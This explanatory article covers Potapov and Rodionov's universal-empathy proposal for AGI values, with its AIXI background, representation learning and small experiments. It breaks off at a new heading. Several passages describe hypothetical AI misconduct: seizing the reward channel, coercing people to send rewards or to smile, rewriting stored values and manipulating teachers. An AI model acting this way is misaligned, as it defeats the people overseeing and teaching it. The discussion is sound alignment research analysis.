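# Sergey Rodionov and Alexey Potapov on universal empathy as a source of values for artificial general intelligence

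## Who proposed universal empathy, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Universal empathy is a proposal for giving values to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and act across arbitrary tasks. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) proposed that an AGI should learn which states of the world are valuable, partly by detecting other agents and adopting their values. They meant this to replace the usual design, in which an agent collects as much reward as it can. They developed the idea as a change to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and tried simplified versions in small simulated environments.

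### The authors

Alexey Potapov came to the subject from computer vision. According to his Lifeboat Foundation profile, *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*, he received a diploma in astronomy and mathematics from St Petersburg State University in 2002, a doctorate from the Vavilov State Optical Institute in 2005 and a higher doctorate in computer science from ITMO University in 2008. He ran a computer vision laboratory at the Vavilov institute until 2014, and taught at ITMO and, from 2013, at St Petersburg State University. He joined SingularityNET in March 2018, according to The Org's *Alexey Potapov*, and became its Chief AGI Officer. Underline's speaker biography, *Alexey Potapov*, describes him as head of SingularityNET's AGI laboratory. With Goertzel, Bogdanov and eleven others, he co-wrote *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an overview of the AGI software framework Hyperon.

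Sergey Rodionov was an astrophysicist, and his best documented early work concerns simulated galaxies. If a simulation starts out of equilibrium, the model galaxy quickly rearranges itself and ends up with a different distribution of mass from the one the researcher meant to study. In *Extensions and applications of the iterative method*, Rodionov and Athanassoula (2011) dealt with this by letting the system evolve briefly, resetting the chosen quantities to their intended values, and repeating this until the system settled. In the lecture notes *Bars and secular evolution in disk galaxies* (2012), Athanassoula named heavy computation as the method's only disadvantage. Rodionov's careers in astrophysics and AGI overlapped. The empathy paper lists him under both the Laboratoire d'Astrophysique de Marseille and AIDEUS, the AGI project he shared with Potapov. Both men were at SingularityNET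 by the time they and their colleagues published *Vision System for AGI* (2018).

Rodionov's latest AI work concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a coding agent that writes its model of a game as a Python program, checks the program by replaying past moves through it, and rewrites it to be simpler. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. Two months later, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of the agent to find out which parts mattered. The version with every part scored highest throughout the main study, sometimes narrowly. But with the newer gpt-5.6-sol at maximum effort, a version that only had to describe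 the game in words also completed every public level. Rodionov limits that result to the public games, which are older than the model.

### Publication and early readership

Potapov and Rodionov's paper on universal empathy came out of AGI-Impacts, a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, jointly with the fifth annual AGI conference. Müller, who organized the event with Nick Bostrom and edited the journal issue that followed, reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that the organizers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. Potapov and Rodionov posted a preprint in August 2013. The final version appeared in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, volume 26, issue 3, pages 405–416, as one of the issue's nine contributions.

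Few people read Potapov and Rodionov's paper at first. It appeared in *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. By 9 June 2015, the issue's contents page listed 97 views and one citing article for the paper. Only two of the issue's nine papers had fewer views. Steve Omohundro's had 17,559, and Anders Sandberg's, on the ethics of brain emulations, had 2,020. The one citation may not mean much, because each of the nine papers had at least one and Müller's editorial, which cites them all, is a likely source. The view counter covers only the journal's own site and misses anyone who read the preprint.

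### Reinforcement learning

The proposal starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number $r_t$, the reward. Its task is to act so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. Many methods do this by estimating a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

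$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the agent has good estimates of $Q$, it can look up the action with the highest value in its current state. "Value" here is just the predicted sum of these discounted rewards. Potapov and Rodionov quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook: "without rewards there could be no values."

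### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff probability

Simple reinforcement learning works when the agent can see the state and will meet each state many times. A general agent can't rely on either condition, and has to guess from a long stream of inputs what kind of world is producing them. Universal induction is a theory of how to make that guess while assuming only that some program could generate the world.

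Its basic measure is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal computer $U$, the reference machine, and write $l(p)$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For a record of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that can print it. Using a different reference machine would change these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

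Ray Solomonoff's approach uses every program that fits, and not just the shortest. In the notation of Potapov and colleagues, the Solomonoff probability of $x$ is

$$P_U(x) = \sum_{\mu:\,U[\mu]=x*} 2^{-l(\mu)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs $\mu$ whose output begins with $x$. There is a physical way to read the formula, which Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, uses as the definition: feed the machine fair coin flips in place of a program, and $P_U(x)$ is the chance that its output starts with $x$. A particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits with probability of about one in a million. Short explanations therefore dominate the sum. To predict what comes after $x$, the theory compares continuations: the probability that $x'$ follows is $P_U(xx')/P_U(x)$.

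### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI joins this method of prediction to reinforcement learning. In each cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $y_k$ and receives an input $x_k$, which contains an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Potapov and Rodionov write its rule for choosing the next action as

$$y_k = \arg\max_{Y_k}\ \max_{p:\,U(p\,x_{<k})=y_{<k}Y_k}\ \sum_{q:\,U(q\,y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-l(q)}\, V^{pq}_{k m_k}$$

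It is easiest to read from the right.

- $V^{pq}_{k m_k}$ is the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to a horizon $m_k$ if a policy $p$ (a program that chooses actions) runs in an environment $q$ (a program that produces inputs).
- $2^{-l(q)}$ is the weight of that environment, larger for shorter programs.
- The sum takes in every environment program that fits the past: given the agent's earlier actions $y_{<k}$, the program must output exactly the inputs $x_{<k}$ that the agent received.
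- The inner maximum picks the best policy among those that agree with the agent's past actions and continue with a candidate action $Y_k$.
- The outer $\arg\max$ picks the candidate action whose best policy scores highest.

Suppose only two environment programs fit the history, and one is three bits shorter than the other, so it gets eight times the weight. Policy A would earn 5 in the more likely environment and 0 in the other, while policy B would earn 2 in the more likely environment and 20 in the other. A scores $8 \times 5 + 0 = 40$ and B scores $8 \times 2 + 20 = 36$, so AIXI takes the first action of policy A. Under the full rule, AIXI compares all policies across all environments that fit the history, which no computer can do.

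### The AIDEUS programme

AIDEUS, with Potapov as principal investigator, aimed to get from this ideal to a working and safe AGI. Potapov, Rodionov and two colleagues set out its programme in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012). They saw AGI research as split between two camps. Builders of cognitive architectures assembled modules for functions such as vision, memory and planning. Their systems ran on real computers but could represent only some kinds of regularity. Theorists had AIXI and its relatives, which can represent any computable regularity but need practically infinite resources. Potapov and his colleagues proposed to start from the theoretical side, with a small universal core called Ideal Minimal Intelligence, and add human cognitive functions to it as a "cognitive bias", meaning prior information and search shortcuts that make some hypotheses quicker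 to find without ruling any out.

They went through the functions one at a time. Perception comes first because the need for it is so plain. A universal agent that searched directly for a program to explain an image of millions of bits would face far more than $10^{100000}$ candidates, and a built-in preference for regularities common in the real world cuts the search down. Planning lets the agent reuse the results of earlier searches and think in generalized actions, instead of rebuilding its whole search tree at every step. Attention directs limited computation to the most informative or important part of a scene. A theory of mind, meaning a ready-made way of modelling other agents, spares an agent the very long interaction that an unbiased one would need to work out from nothing that other minds exist. In their view, none of these functions extends what the core could do in principle.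 Hutter (2012) took a compatible view of AIXI itself, arguing in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the model has most or all of the properties of an intelligent rational agent, and that most of these have to emerge without anyone building them in. AIDEUS wanted to build them in because waiting for them to emerge might mean repeating the whole of evolution.

Potapov and colleagues argue for starting with universality because, they claim, no combination of non-universal functions can yield a universal intelligence. They state this more firmly than they support it, since computers are universal but consist of logic gates, which are not. They seem right on the weaker point that existing learning algorithms each search a restricted space of models, and that combining several does not by itself remove the restriction. They also only sketched the programme and left most of its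 mathematics to later papers.

Rodionov and Potapov had the most trouble with motivation. AIXI takes its measure of success as given and never revises it, which they considered a limit on its universality. They noted that other agents can pass on models of the world, policies "and even value functions". Given enough time, an unbiased universal agent could learn much of this from society, but perhaps not the values, and the empathy paper addresses that problem.

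### Why rewards and ready-made values both fail

Potapov and Rodionov attribute the danger to what AIXI maximizes. Reward reaches the agent as part of its input, and $V$ adds up whatever numbers arrive there. Suppose that people set the rewards by hand and send high numbers only when the agent has done something good for them. AIXI still ranks policies by the numbers alone. The agent can get more reward than good work would bring if it seizes the reward channel and feeds it the maximum, or forces people to send the maximum. Once its models of the world are good enough to predict that such a policy would succeed, the formula selects it. Rewards read from human faces have the same problem, since an agent can force people to smile without making them happy.

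This argument rests on the form of the rule, and the authors do not prove it as a theorem. It applies only to an agent that can physically reach the reward channel, or the people behind it, and that has learned enough to foresee the result. An AGI would probably meet both conditions, because it is meant to learn to predict and control its surroundings. Better rewards do not help either, because they change only what people send, and the agent's best policy is to stop depending on that.

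Replacing the reward signal with a value function written in advance is difficult because a safe value function has to refer to high-level things in the real world, such as people and what harms them. What Rodionov and Potapov call a "newborn" agent has no concept of these. It has only a stream of inputs and a collection of programs that reproduce the stream. Each program in AIXI's sum is an undivided model of everything, and no part of it need correspond to a person. A programmer who writes the value function before the agent has learned anything therefore cannot link the word "person" to anything in the agent's models.

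Simple goals are easier to write, but they go wrong in other ways. A survival function, as Potapov and colleagues had pointed out in 2012, has just two values, alive and dead, and a single agent that has never been dead has no experience from which to predict death. Pain and pleasure are easier to build in and give earlier warning, but they are only rough guides to survival, which sometimes depends on enduring pain or refusing pleasure. An agent built to seek pleasure and avoid pain will do so even when this makes it less likely to survive. A purely curious agent, which values only new knowledge, has reason to gather computing power and other resources without limit and to protect its reward channel. Potapov and Rodionov thought that this could end in human extinction.

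Rodionov and Potapov concluded that an agent has to acquire its values during its life from people or other "adult" agents that already have them. Some signal has to carry those values, but an agent that maximizes the signal would still try to seize the channel that delivers it. "Paradoxically, rewards should not be valuable themselves," they wrote. The agent should treat rewards as evidence of which states of the world its teachers value, and pursue those states.

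## How can an agent value states of the world instead of rewards?

An agent that pursues valuable states needs a model of the world with states in it, meaning descriptions of a situation that can recur and that help predict what comes next. Each of AIXI's models is a single undivided program with no such states. Potapov and Rodionov attribute this to AIXI's generality. AIXI has to work in environments that change or that the agent sees only in part, where the latest input cannot serve as the state because it can leave out relevant facts, as a single photograph of a ball leaves out which way the ball is moving.

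Several inputs in a row work better, since two photographs taken a moment apart show the direction of motion. Takens' theorem, a result about dynamical systems, says that a finite run of past observations is enough to reconstruct the state of a system with finitely many dimensions. But there are so many possible runs that an agent would never meet most of them, so it could not learn what each is worth. It has to recognize that many different runs come from the same kind of situation. Rodionov and Potapov use universal induction for this. The agent looks for one program that can rebuild each segment of its history from a short description, and it treats these descriptions as states.

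### The RMDL principle

The method comes from Potapov and Rodionov (2012), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*. They begin with the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $\alpha$ and split the shortest program for it into a regular part $\mu$ and a random part $\delta$. If the data are noisy points along a line, $\mu$ states the line and $\delta$ states how far each point lies from it. The minimum description length (MDL) principle picks the model with the smallest total:

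$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu}\left[\,l(\mu) + K(\alpha \mid \mu)\,\right]$$

Here $K(\alpha \mid \mu)$ is the length of the shortest $\delta$ that completes the description. A wigglier curve would pass closer to the points and shorten $\delta$, but describing the curve would take more bits.

This deals with one string. A vision program handles thousands of images and analyses each separately, which is wasteful if the images have anything in common:

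$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i) \gg K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n)$$

Every separate description has to repeat what the images share. The remedy is to state the shared part once, in a program $S$, and describe each image with the help of $S$:

$$K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n) \approx \min_{S}\left(l(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i \mid S)\right)$$

Suppose each of 100 images takes 1,000 bits to describe alone, and 900 of those bits are the same for every image. Describing the images separately takes 100,000 bits. Moving the 900 shared bits into $S$ reduces the total to $900 + 100 \times 100 = 10{,}900$ bits.

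A program $S$ is a representation of a collection of strings if every string $\alpha$ in the collection has some description $\mu\delta$ such that $U(S\mu\delta) = \alpha$, where $\mu$ is a model and $\delta$ is the data encoded with it. $S$ describes a class of problems, while $\mu$ describes a single case. Under the representational MDL (RMDL) principle, the best model of a string within a given representation is the one that minimizes the combined length of $\mu$ and $\delta$. The best representation minimizes its own length plus the summed length of the shortest descriptions made with it. Potapov introduced the principle in 2008 to compare ways of representing images.

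Representations also greatly reduce the computation needed to search for models. Finding a program of $l$ bits by trying every candidate takes about $2^l$ trials. If three segments have 10-bit descriptions, an agent that searches for all three jointly faces $2^{10} \times 2^{10} \times 2^{10} = 2^{30}$ combinations, about 1.07 billion. Searching for them one at a time takes $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$ trials. Finding the representation $S$, which is $l(S)$ bits long, multiplies both figures by $2^{l(S)}$, so the ratio stays at about 350,000 to one. But even an $S$ of only 20 bits multiplies the work by about a million, and a representation of the visual world would be far longer.

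The reduction in computation also depends on knowing where to divide the data. A vision system receives separate images, while a universal agent receives one continuous stream, and Potapov and Rodionov admit that the agent isn't given the boundaries between segments. Dividing the stream also makes the total model longer, because separate descriptions repeat information that neighbouring segments share. They describe this as trading computational complexity for algorithmic complexity. They think a better version would use Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length.

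They also had no representation for actions. People plan in units such as "open the door" and rarely think about single muscle movements, and an agent that did the same could search much less. But a generalized action is useful only if it leaves fewer chains of actions to search, and Potapov and Rodionov had no criterion that took into account how much search was needed.

### Stacked levels and fixed values

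In the agent's case, $S$ takes a description $q_i$ and the agent's past actions $y_{<k}$ and outputs one segment of its inputs:

$$U(S\,q_i\,y_{<k}) = x_{m_i+1:m_{i+1}}$$

The $q_i$ are the generalized states. If the agent splits each $q_i$ again into a regular part and noise, two views of the same kitchen can count as one state even though their pixels differ.

A representation built from early experience will fit later experience badly, so the agent has to improve it. But the agent's values refer to states of $S$, and changing $S$ can leave them referring to nothing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and proposed translating the values into the new representation. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five.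 De Blanc's program searched for a probabilistic map between the two models under which each could predict the other's movements and observations. The best map from ten runs matched the ends to the ends and divided the new model's middle location about equally between the old model's two middle locations. The translated goal assigned 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is not practical for large models.

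Potapov and Rodionov avoid translation by never discarding the old representation. When the sequence of states $q_1, q_2, \dots$ turns out to contain regularities of its own, the agent builds a second representation that describes that sequence, and later a third on top of the second:

$$U\!\left(S^{(l)}\{q_1^{(l)}\dots q_{n^{(l)}}^{(l)}\}\,y_{<k}\right) = q^{(l-1)}_{1:n^{(l-1)}}$$

The agent needs the higher levels for prediction anyway. If the descriptions at one level really were independent, it could not predict the next description from the previous one.

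At first the agent has only short runs of input to serve as states, and it maximizes rewards like any other reinforcement learner. During this time people send it "true" rewards, which reflect what they value. After it has built a representation, it computes how good each action $y$ is in each state $s$:

$$Q(s,y) = \max_{p}\ \sum_{\{q_i\}:\,q_k=s} 2^{-l(\{q_i\})}\,V^{p\{q_i\}}_{k m_k}$$

This is AIXI's score, restricted to models in which the current state is $s$ and to policies that take action $y$ next. The agent then keeps these numbers fixed and either acts on them in place of the rewards or adds them to the rewards as an internal term.

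Teachers can use the agent's fixed values to teach it the next level. If the agent does something wrong, they can bring about a state it already values less, without sending it a numerical reward. Rodionov and Potapov compare this to raising children. A small child who already likes a warm voice can learn from it that sharing is good. The value of sharing then belongs to a richer picture of the world than the value of the voice does.

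Potapov and Rodionov say that they cannot prove the scheme safe, and that low-level values are not very predictive or discriminating. Their representation paper adds the difficulty that the agent builds its levels from the bottom up and settles each before it knows what the next will need. Searching all levels at once would give the best result but take too much computation, so they suggest keeping several candidate models at each level and letting the levels support or suppress one another. Each level passes up only the regular part of its descriptions and drops the rest as noise. If the first level drops a faint sign of human distress, no higher-level value can depend on it.

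A generalized state describes the agent's inputs, so what the agent values depends on how it represents them. If its representation does not distinguish pleased people from a screen that shows pleased people, the agent will value both equally, and if it can control its own sensors, it could settle for producing the image. Avoiding reward seizure therefore depends on the quality of the representation when values are fixed on states. This may well be an improvement, because distinguishing people from pictures is useful for other purposes too, but the description-length criterion does not guarantee that the representation will do so.

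### Dewey's and Hibbard's alternatives

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, which rates how good each outcome is. This "value learner" assigns probabilities to many possible functions and updates them using whatever the designer has defined as evidence. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that people want a lake preserved and a 20 percent chance that they want it drained, it evaluates each action under both possibilities and weights the results by those probabilities. Potapov and Rodionov objected that Dewey gave only a general framework, without technical details of how to achieve safety. That seems fair, since the designer still has to define what counts as evidence. Their own scheme leaves a similar gap, because someone has to supply the true rewards.

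Later work developed parts of Dewey's idea. The agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses each reward as evidence about a true utility function over states, and allows for the possibility that tampering has distorted the observed reward. However, this agent is given the set of states in advance, whereas the RMDL principle was supposed to supply it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a utility to each possible history of interaction. AIXI then no longer depends on the reward signal, but a history is still a record of actions and inputs, without labels for the parts that correspond to people.

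Keeping an agent uncertain about its values also has an advantage over fixing them level by level. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. An agent with fixed first-level values has a reason to steer its teachers towards second-level values that suit the first. Armstrong says that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though at the time, nobody knew how to build general agents of that kind.

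Bill Hibbard started closer to Potapov and Rodionov. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he defined utility on a model of the environment that the agent has to learn. The designer specifies certain objects in advance, and the agent matches those specifications to objects in its learned model. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard divided the work between two agents. The first only learns, by observing people and finding the most probable program that explains its observations. Many safe, human-level "surrogate" AIs do all its talking and acting. Hibbard proved that this first agent does nothing except report its model. The second agent acts in the world. It queries the model of each person for scores from 0 to 1 for possible futures, then averages the scores with extra weight on improving the low ones. It uses people's values as they stood when it was created, so that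 it gains nothing by changing what they want.

Potapov and Rodionov replied that no one can divide an agent's life in this way, because people with unknown values will keep being born and the model will never be complete. Hibbard had already partly answered this by suggesting that the acting agent keep relearning its model and periodically redefine its utility function to include new people and changing values. He admitted that this carries its own risks. His reliance on the surrogates looks like a bigger weakness, because it assumes that someone can already build safe human-level AI.

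### Can values and capability grow together?

Rodionov and Potapov also thought that a perfectly safe learning stage was unnecessary. How safe an agent has to be depends on its abilities, which depend on how good its model of the world is. An infant AGI cannot plan to seize computing resources if its model does not represent computers or the people who own them. Its values can therefore be crude at first and improve along with its model.

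The argument works if capability grows slowly enough for the teaching to keep up. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects the teaching to fall behind. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system quickly becomes competent in fields far from its training while the good behaviour it learned earlier fails to carry over. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to have descendants. Humans later became intelligent enough to aim at having descendants directly, but they invented condoms instead. Soares argues that many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, and that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards ours. *Sharp left turn discourse* sets out the optimistic reply, that an agent robustly motivated to be helpful can apply that motivation in many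 new situations, and the pessimist's response, which is to ask whether the agent was ever robustly motivated.

AI capabilities sometimes jump between generations. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in performance and a rate of improvement two to three times faster. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. These comparisons are between separately trained models, while Potapov and Rodionov were writing about a single agent as it develops, but a jump could also happen in their design. When the agent finds a new level of representation, it can immediately predict and plan in the new terms, but it needs time to learn the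 values for that level. Until then it has more ability but only its old, less discriminating values to direct it. Delaying planning at each new level until the teachers had taught the agent the values for it would help, but Potapov and Rodionov do not propose this.

### The first experiment

Potapov and Rodionov tested whether an agent can keep values after the rewards that taught them have stopped. They used SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After each step it adjusts its estimate $Q$ of future reward:

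$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The bracket holds the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one.

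In the first stage the agent receives two rewards added together. The somatic reward $r^{(1)}$ stands for built-in pleasure and pain, and the social reward $r^{(2)}$ for what teachers convey. At the end of the stage the agent stores a copy of its estimates as $Q'$. The social reward then stops, and the experimenters replace all the somatic rewards with new random ones, so the agent has to go on learning. From here on it uses the same rule but adds a share of the stored value to each reward, so that $r_t$ becomes

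$$r_t + (1-\gamma)\,\gamma_m\,Q'(s_t,a_t)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ converts $Q'$, a long-run total, into the one-step amount the agent needs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant reward of 0.5 gives $Q = 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + \dots = 5$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives 0.5 again. The other factor, $\gamma_m$, balances social against somatic rewards. Teachers may want to exaggerate social rewards during the first stage, and $\gamma_m$ can compensate for that afterwards.

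The separate copy matters because ordinary SARSA overwrites what it has learned. Once the penalties stop, each visit to a forbidden place teaches the agent that nothing bad happens there.

The test environments have a single starting state followed by ten levels of five states each. From the start, the agent can move to any state on level 1. It then moves down one level at a time to level 10, where each state has only one action, which leads back to the start. Taking that action from the first state on level 10 gives a social reward of −100, and every other social reward is 0. Somatic rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent can't avoid the penalty once it reaches that state, so it has to learn to choose a different path on earlier levels.

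There were three versions of the environment. In the deterministic one, each state on levels 1 to 9 has four actions, and each action always leads to the same randomly chosen state on the next level. In the stochastic one, each state has two actions, and each action has two possible results with randomly set probabilities. The regular version also has two actions, but each leads with equal chance to one of two neighbouring positions on the next level. Potapov and Rodionov averaged the results over a large number of generated environments.

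| Environment | Measure | Social reward kept | Social reward removed | Replaced by $Q'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Mean reward per action | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| | "Bad states" | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Stochastic | Mean reward per action | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| | "Bad states" | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Regular | Mean reward per action | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |
| | "Bad states" | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

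The mean reward includes both somatic and social rewards for all three agents, even those that no longer received social rewards. The agent with stored values did about as well as the one that never lost its social reward, and far better than the one that simply lost it. Potapov and Rodionov called the result expected.

The percentages do not fit the mean rewards. One trip from the start and back takes 11 actions. If 78.4 percent of trips had ended in the bad action, the penalty would have averaged $100 \times 0.784 / 11 \approx 7.1$ per action. Somatic rewards can add at most 1, so the mean would have been below −6, but the reported mean is −1.14. The other two percentages for the agent that lost its social reward are also inconsistent with its mean rewards. The percentage cannot be a share of all actions either, because the bad action can occur at most once in 11, so it must measure something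 that the paper does not define. The mean of −1.14 implies that between about 12 and 24 percent of trips ended badly. This is plausible for an agent that ignores the danger, since one in five of the final states is the forbidden one. The mean rewards are more reliable evidence than the percentages, and the stored values also do better by that measure.

The test was easy for stored values. The somatic rewards changed between the stages, but the layout of the environment and the location of the forbidden state did not, so the old estimates still guided the agent correctly. The agent was given its states and did not have to learn a representation, so the RMDL part of the proposal remains untested. It also had no action that could interfere with its rewards. Formally, it still maximized a sum of rewards, one of which now came from its own memory, and a more capable agent might find a way to rewrite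 that memory.

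## How can an agent detect others and adopt their values?

In the experiment with stored values, people still had to send the social rewards. Potapov and Rodionov expected that controlling an AGI's values by hand forever would be hard, and they preferred an agent that works out for itself what people value. Such an agent needs a world model that represents other agents as separate parts with their own values.

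### A world model with room for other agents

The model has one program for the environment and one for each other agent:

$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\, xy^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

$\tilde p^{(i)}$ is the program for agent $i$, and $xy^{(i)}_{<k}$ is what the learner supposes that agent has seen and done so far. The environment program $q_{env}$ covers everything that has no compact description as an agent. It takes everyone's actions and must output everyone's inputs, including those the learner actually received. In a kitchen with one cook, $q_{env}$ would cover the stove and the food, and $\tilde p^{(1)}$ would turn what the cook has seen into what the cook does next. When $N = 0$, the model reduces to plain AIXI, so the new form can still represent every environment that AIXI can.

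AIXI can already predict other agents, because some of the programs in its sum contain them. It never adopts their values, because its score $V$ adds up only its own rewards. If AIXI learned that a shopkeeper hates theft, it would use this only to predict events that affect its own rewards, such as a call to the police.

Potapov and Rodionov therefore make two changes. The first, "ethical bias," builds the form of world model described above into the agent, so that models containing other agents with their own values are shorter and easier to learn. The second, universal empathy, makes the agent adopt and act on the values of other agents, whatever their policies. "Ethical" is too strong a word for the bias alone, since a swindler also benefits from a good model of other people's wishes.

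In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), Albarracin, Pae and colleagues separated the two steps experimentally. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs that learned to predict each other but gave no weight to each other's payoffs had a mutual cooperation rate of 0.00. Pairs that used the same prediction method but gave the partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 had a rate of 0.95.

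The ethical bias can shorten a model only by a limited amount. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that, under Solomonoff's weighting, a description with no built-in provision for agents can include a general interpreter for them. A built-in provision can therefore shorten the description by at most the interpreter's length, however long the history grows. Even a fixed reduction matters for search, though, because each bit removed halves the number of candidate programs.

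### The detection test

Potapov and Rodionov next tested whether a learner would have reason to believe that another agent exists. They put a learner and an "adult" agent in an environment where the next state depends on the actions of both. Both use SARSA and sometimes act at random. The learner's history contains the states and its own actions and rewards, but not the adult's actions.

The test compares the bits needed to describe this history under two models. An event of probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to describe, so an event with a one in eight chance takes 3. The one-agent model treats everything the adult does as randomness in the environment. The two-agent model predicts each next state better, but it must also include a description of the adult. The SARSA algorithm takes only a few tens of bytes, but the tables take far more. If each agent has four actions, the table of transition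 probabilities is four times as large as in the one-agent model, and the adult's rewards need another table of that size.

Some invented numbers show how the larger model can win. Suppose that the two actions together fully determine the next state, and that the adult has four actions and picks a random one 10 percent of the time. Marking which steps are random takes 0.469 bits a step on average. Naming one of the three other actions takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, but only on a tenth of the steps, which adds 0.158. The total is 0.627 bits a step. If the one-agent model needs 1.5 bits a step and the two-agent model is 5,000 bits longer, they break even after

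$$\frac{5000}{1.5 - 0.627} \approx 5{,}700 \text{ steps.}$$

Under the published formula, however, the two-agent model in the example would never become the shorter description. Potapov and Rodionov estimate that marking the random actions takes about $-k\log_2\varepsilon$ bits over $k$ steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 3.32 bits a step, whereas the standard entropy formula gives 0.47. They may have left out a factor of $\varepsilon$, which would reduce their figure to 0.33 bits a step.

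In their graphs of typical runs, the two-agent description starts out longer and later becomes much shorter, in both deterministic and stochastic environments. They concluded that a learner can detect another agent from its history. But they supplied the true two-agent model, including the adult's learning algorithm, and set aside the problem of searching for it, so the test shows only that a learner would come to favor the right model if it already had it. They also did not compare that model with two-agent models that got the adult's values wrong.

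The two-agent model also has an advantage only while the adult's habits are changing. Once the adult has settled on a preferred action in each state, only its random actions are unpredictable, and in the example above the one-agent model would then need at most the same 0.627 bits a step. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that in the limit the environment looks like one without a second agent. This is a drawback in a method of learning from adults, whose habits may have settled long ago. In richer environments, describing the adult by its goal could save bits. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights but can be described very briefly as an agent whose goal is to win at Go. The detection test did not allow such a saving, because its reward table was as large as its table of transitions.

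### The empathic policy

Potapov and Rodionov used a simpler method for adopting values that does not need the two-agent model. The learner tries to maximize $r^{(1)} + r^{(2)}$, its own reward plus the adult's, but never receives $r^{(2)}$. It takes the same action every time a certain state comes up and counts how often the state recurs, then repeats this with another action. An adult that likes what happens in a state will steer back towards it, so the learner uses the relative frequency of visits as its estimate $Q'(s,a)$ of how much the adult values that action in that state.

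Suppose the learner can play music or stay silent in one state. If the state recurs 80 times while the learner plays music for 1,000 steps, and 40 times while it stays silent for another 1,000, the learner gives music twice the value of silence.

The experiment compared three learners. A selfish one followed only its own rewards, another received the adult's rewards directly, and an empathic one used its own rewards plus the reconstructed $Q'$. The adult earned least alongside the selfish learner and almost the same amount with each of the other two. Those two gave up some of their own reward, which Potapov and Rodionov considered acceptable because the adult's reward was the main goal. They published only bar charts of typical results, without numerical values, the number of runs or any measure of spread, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

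### Does coming back mean approval?

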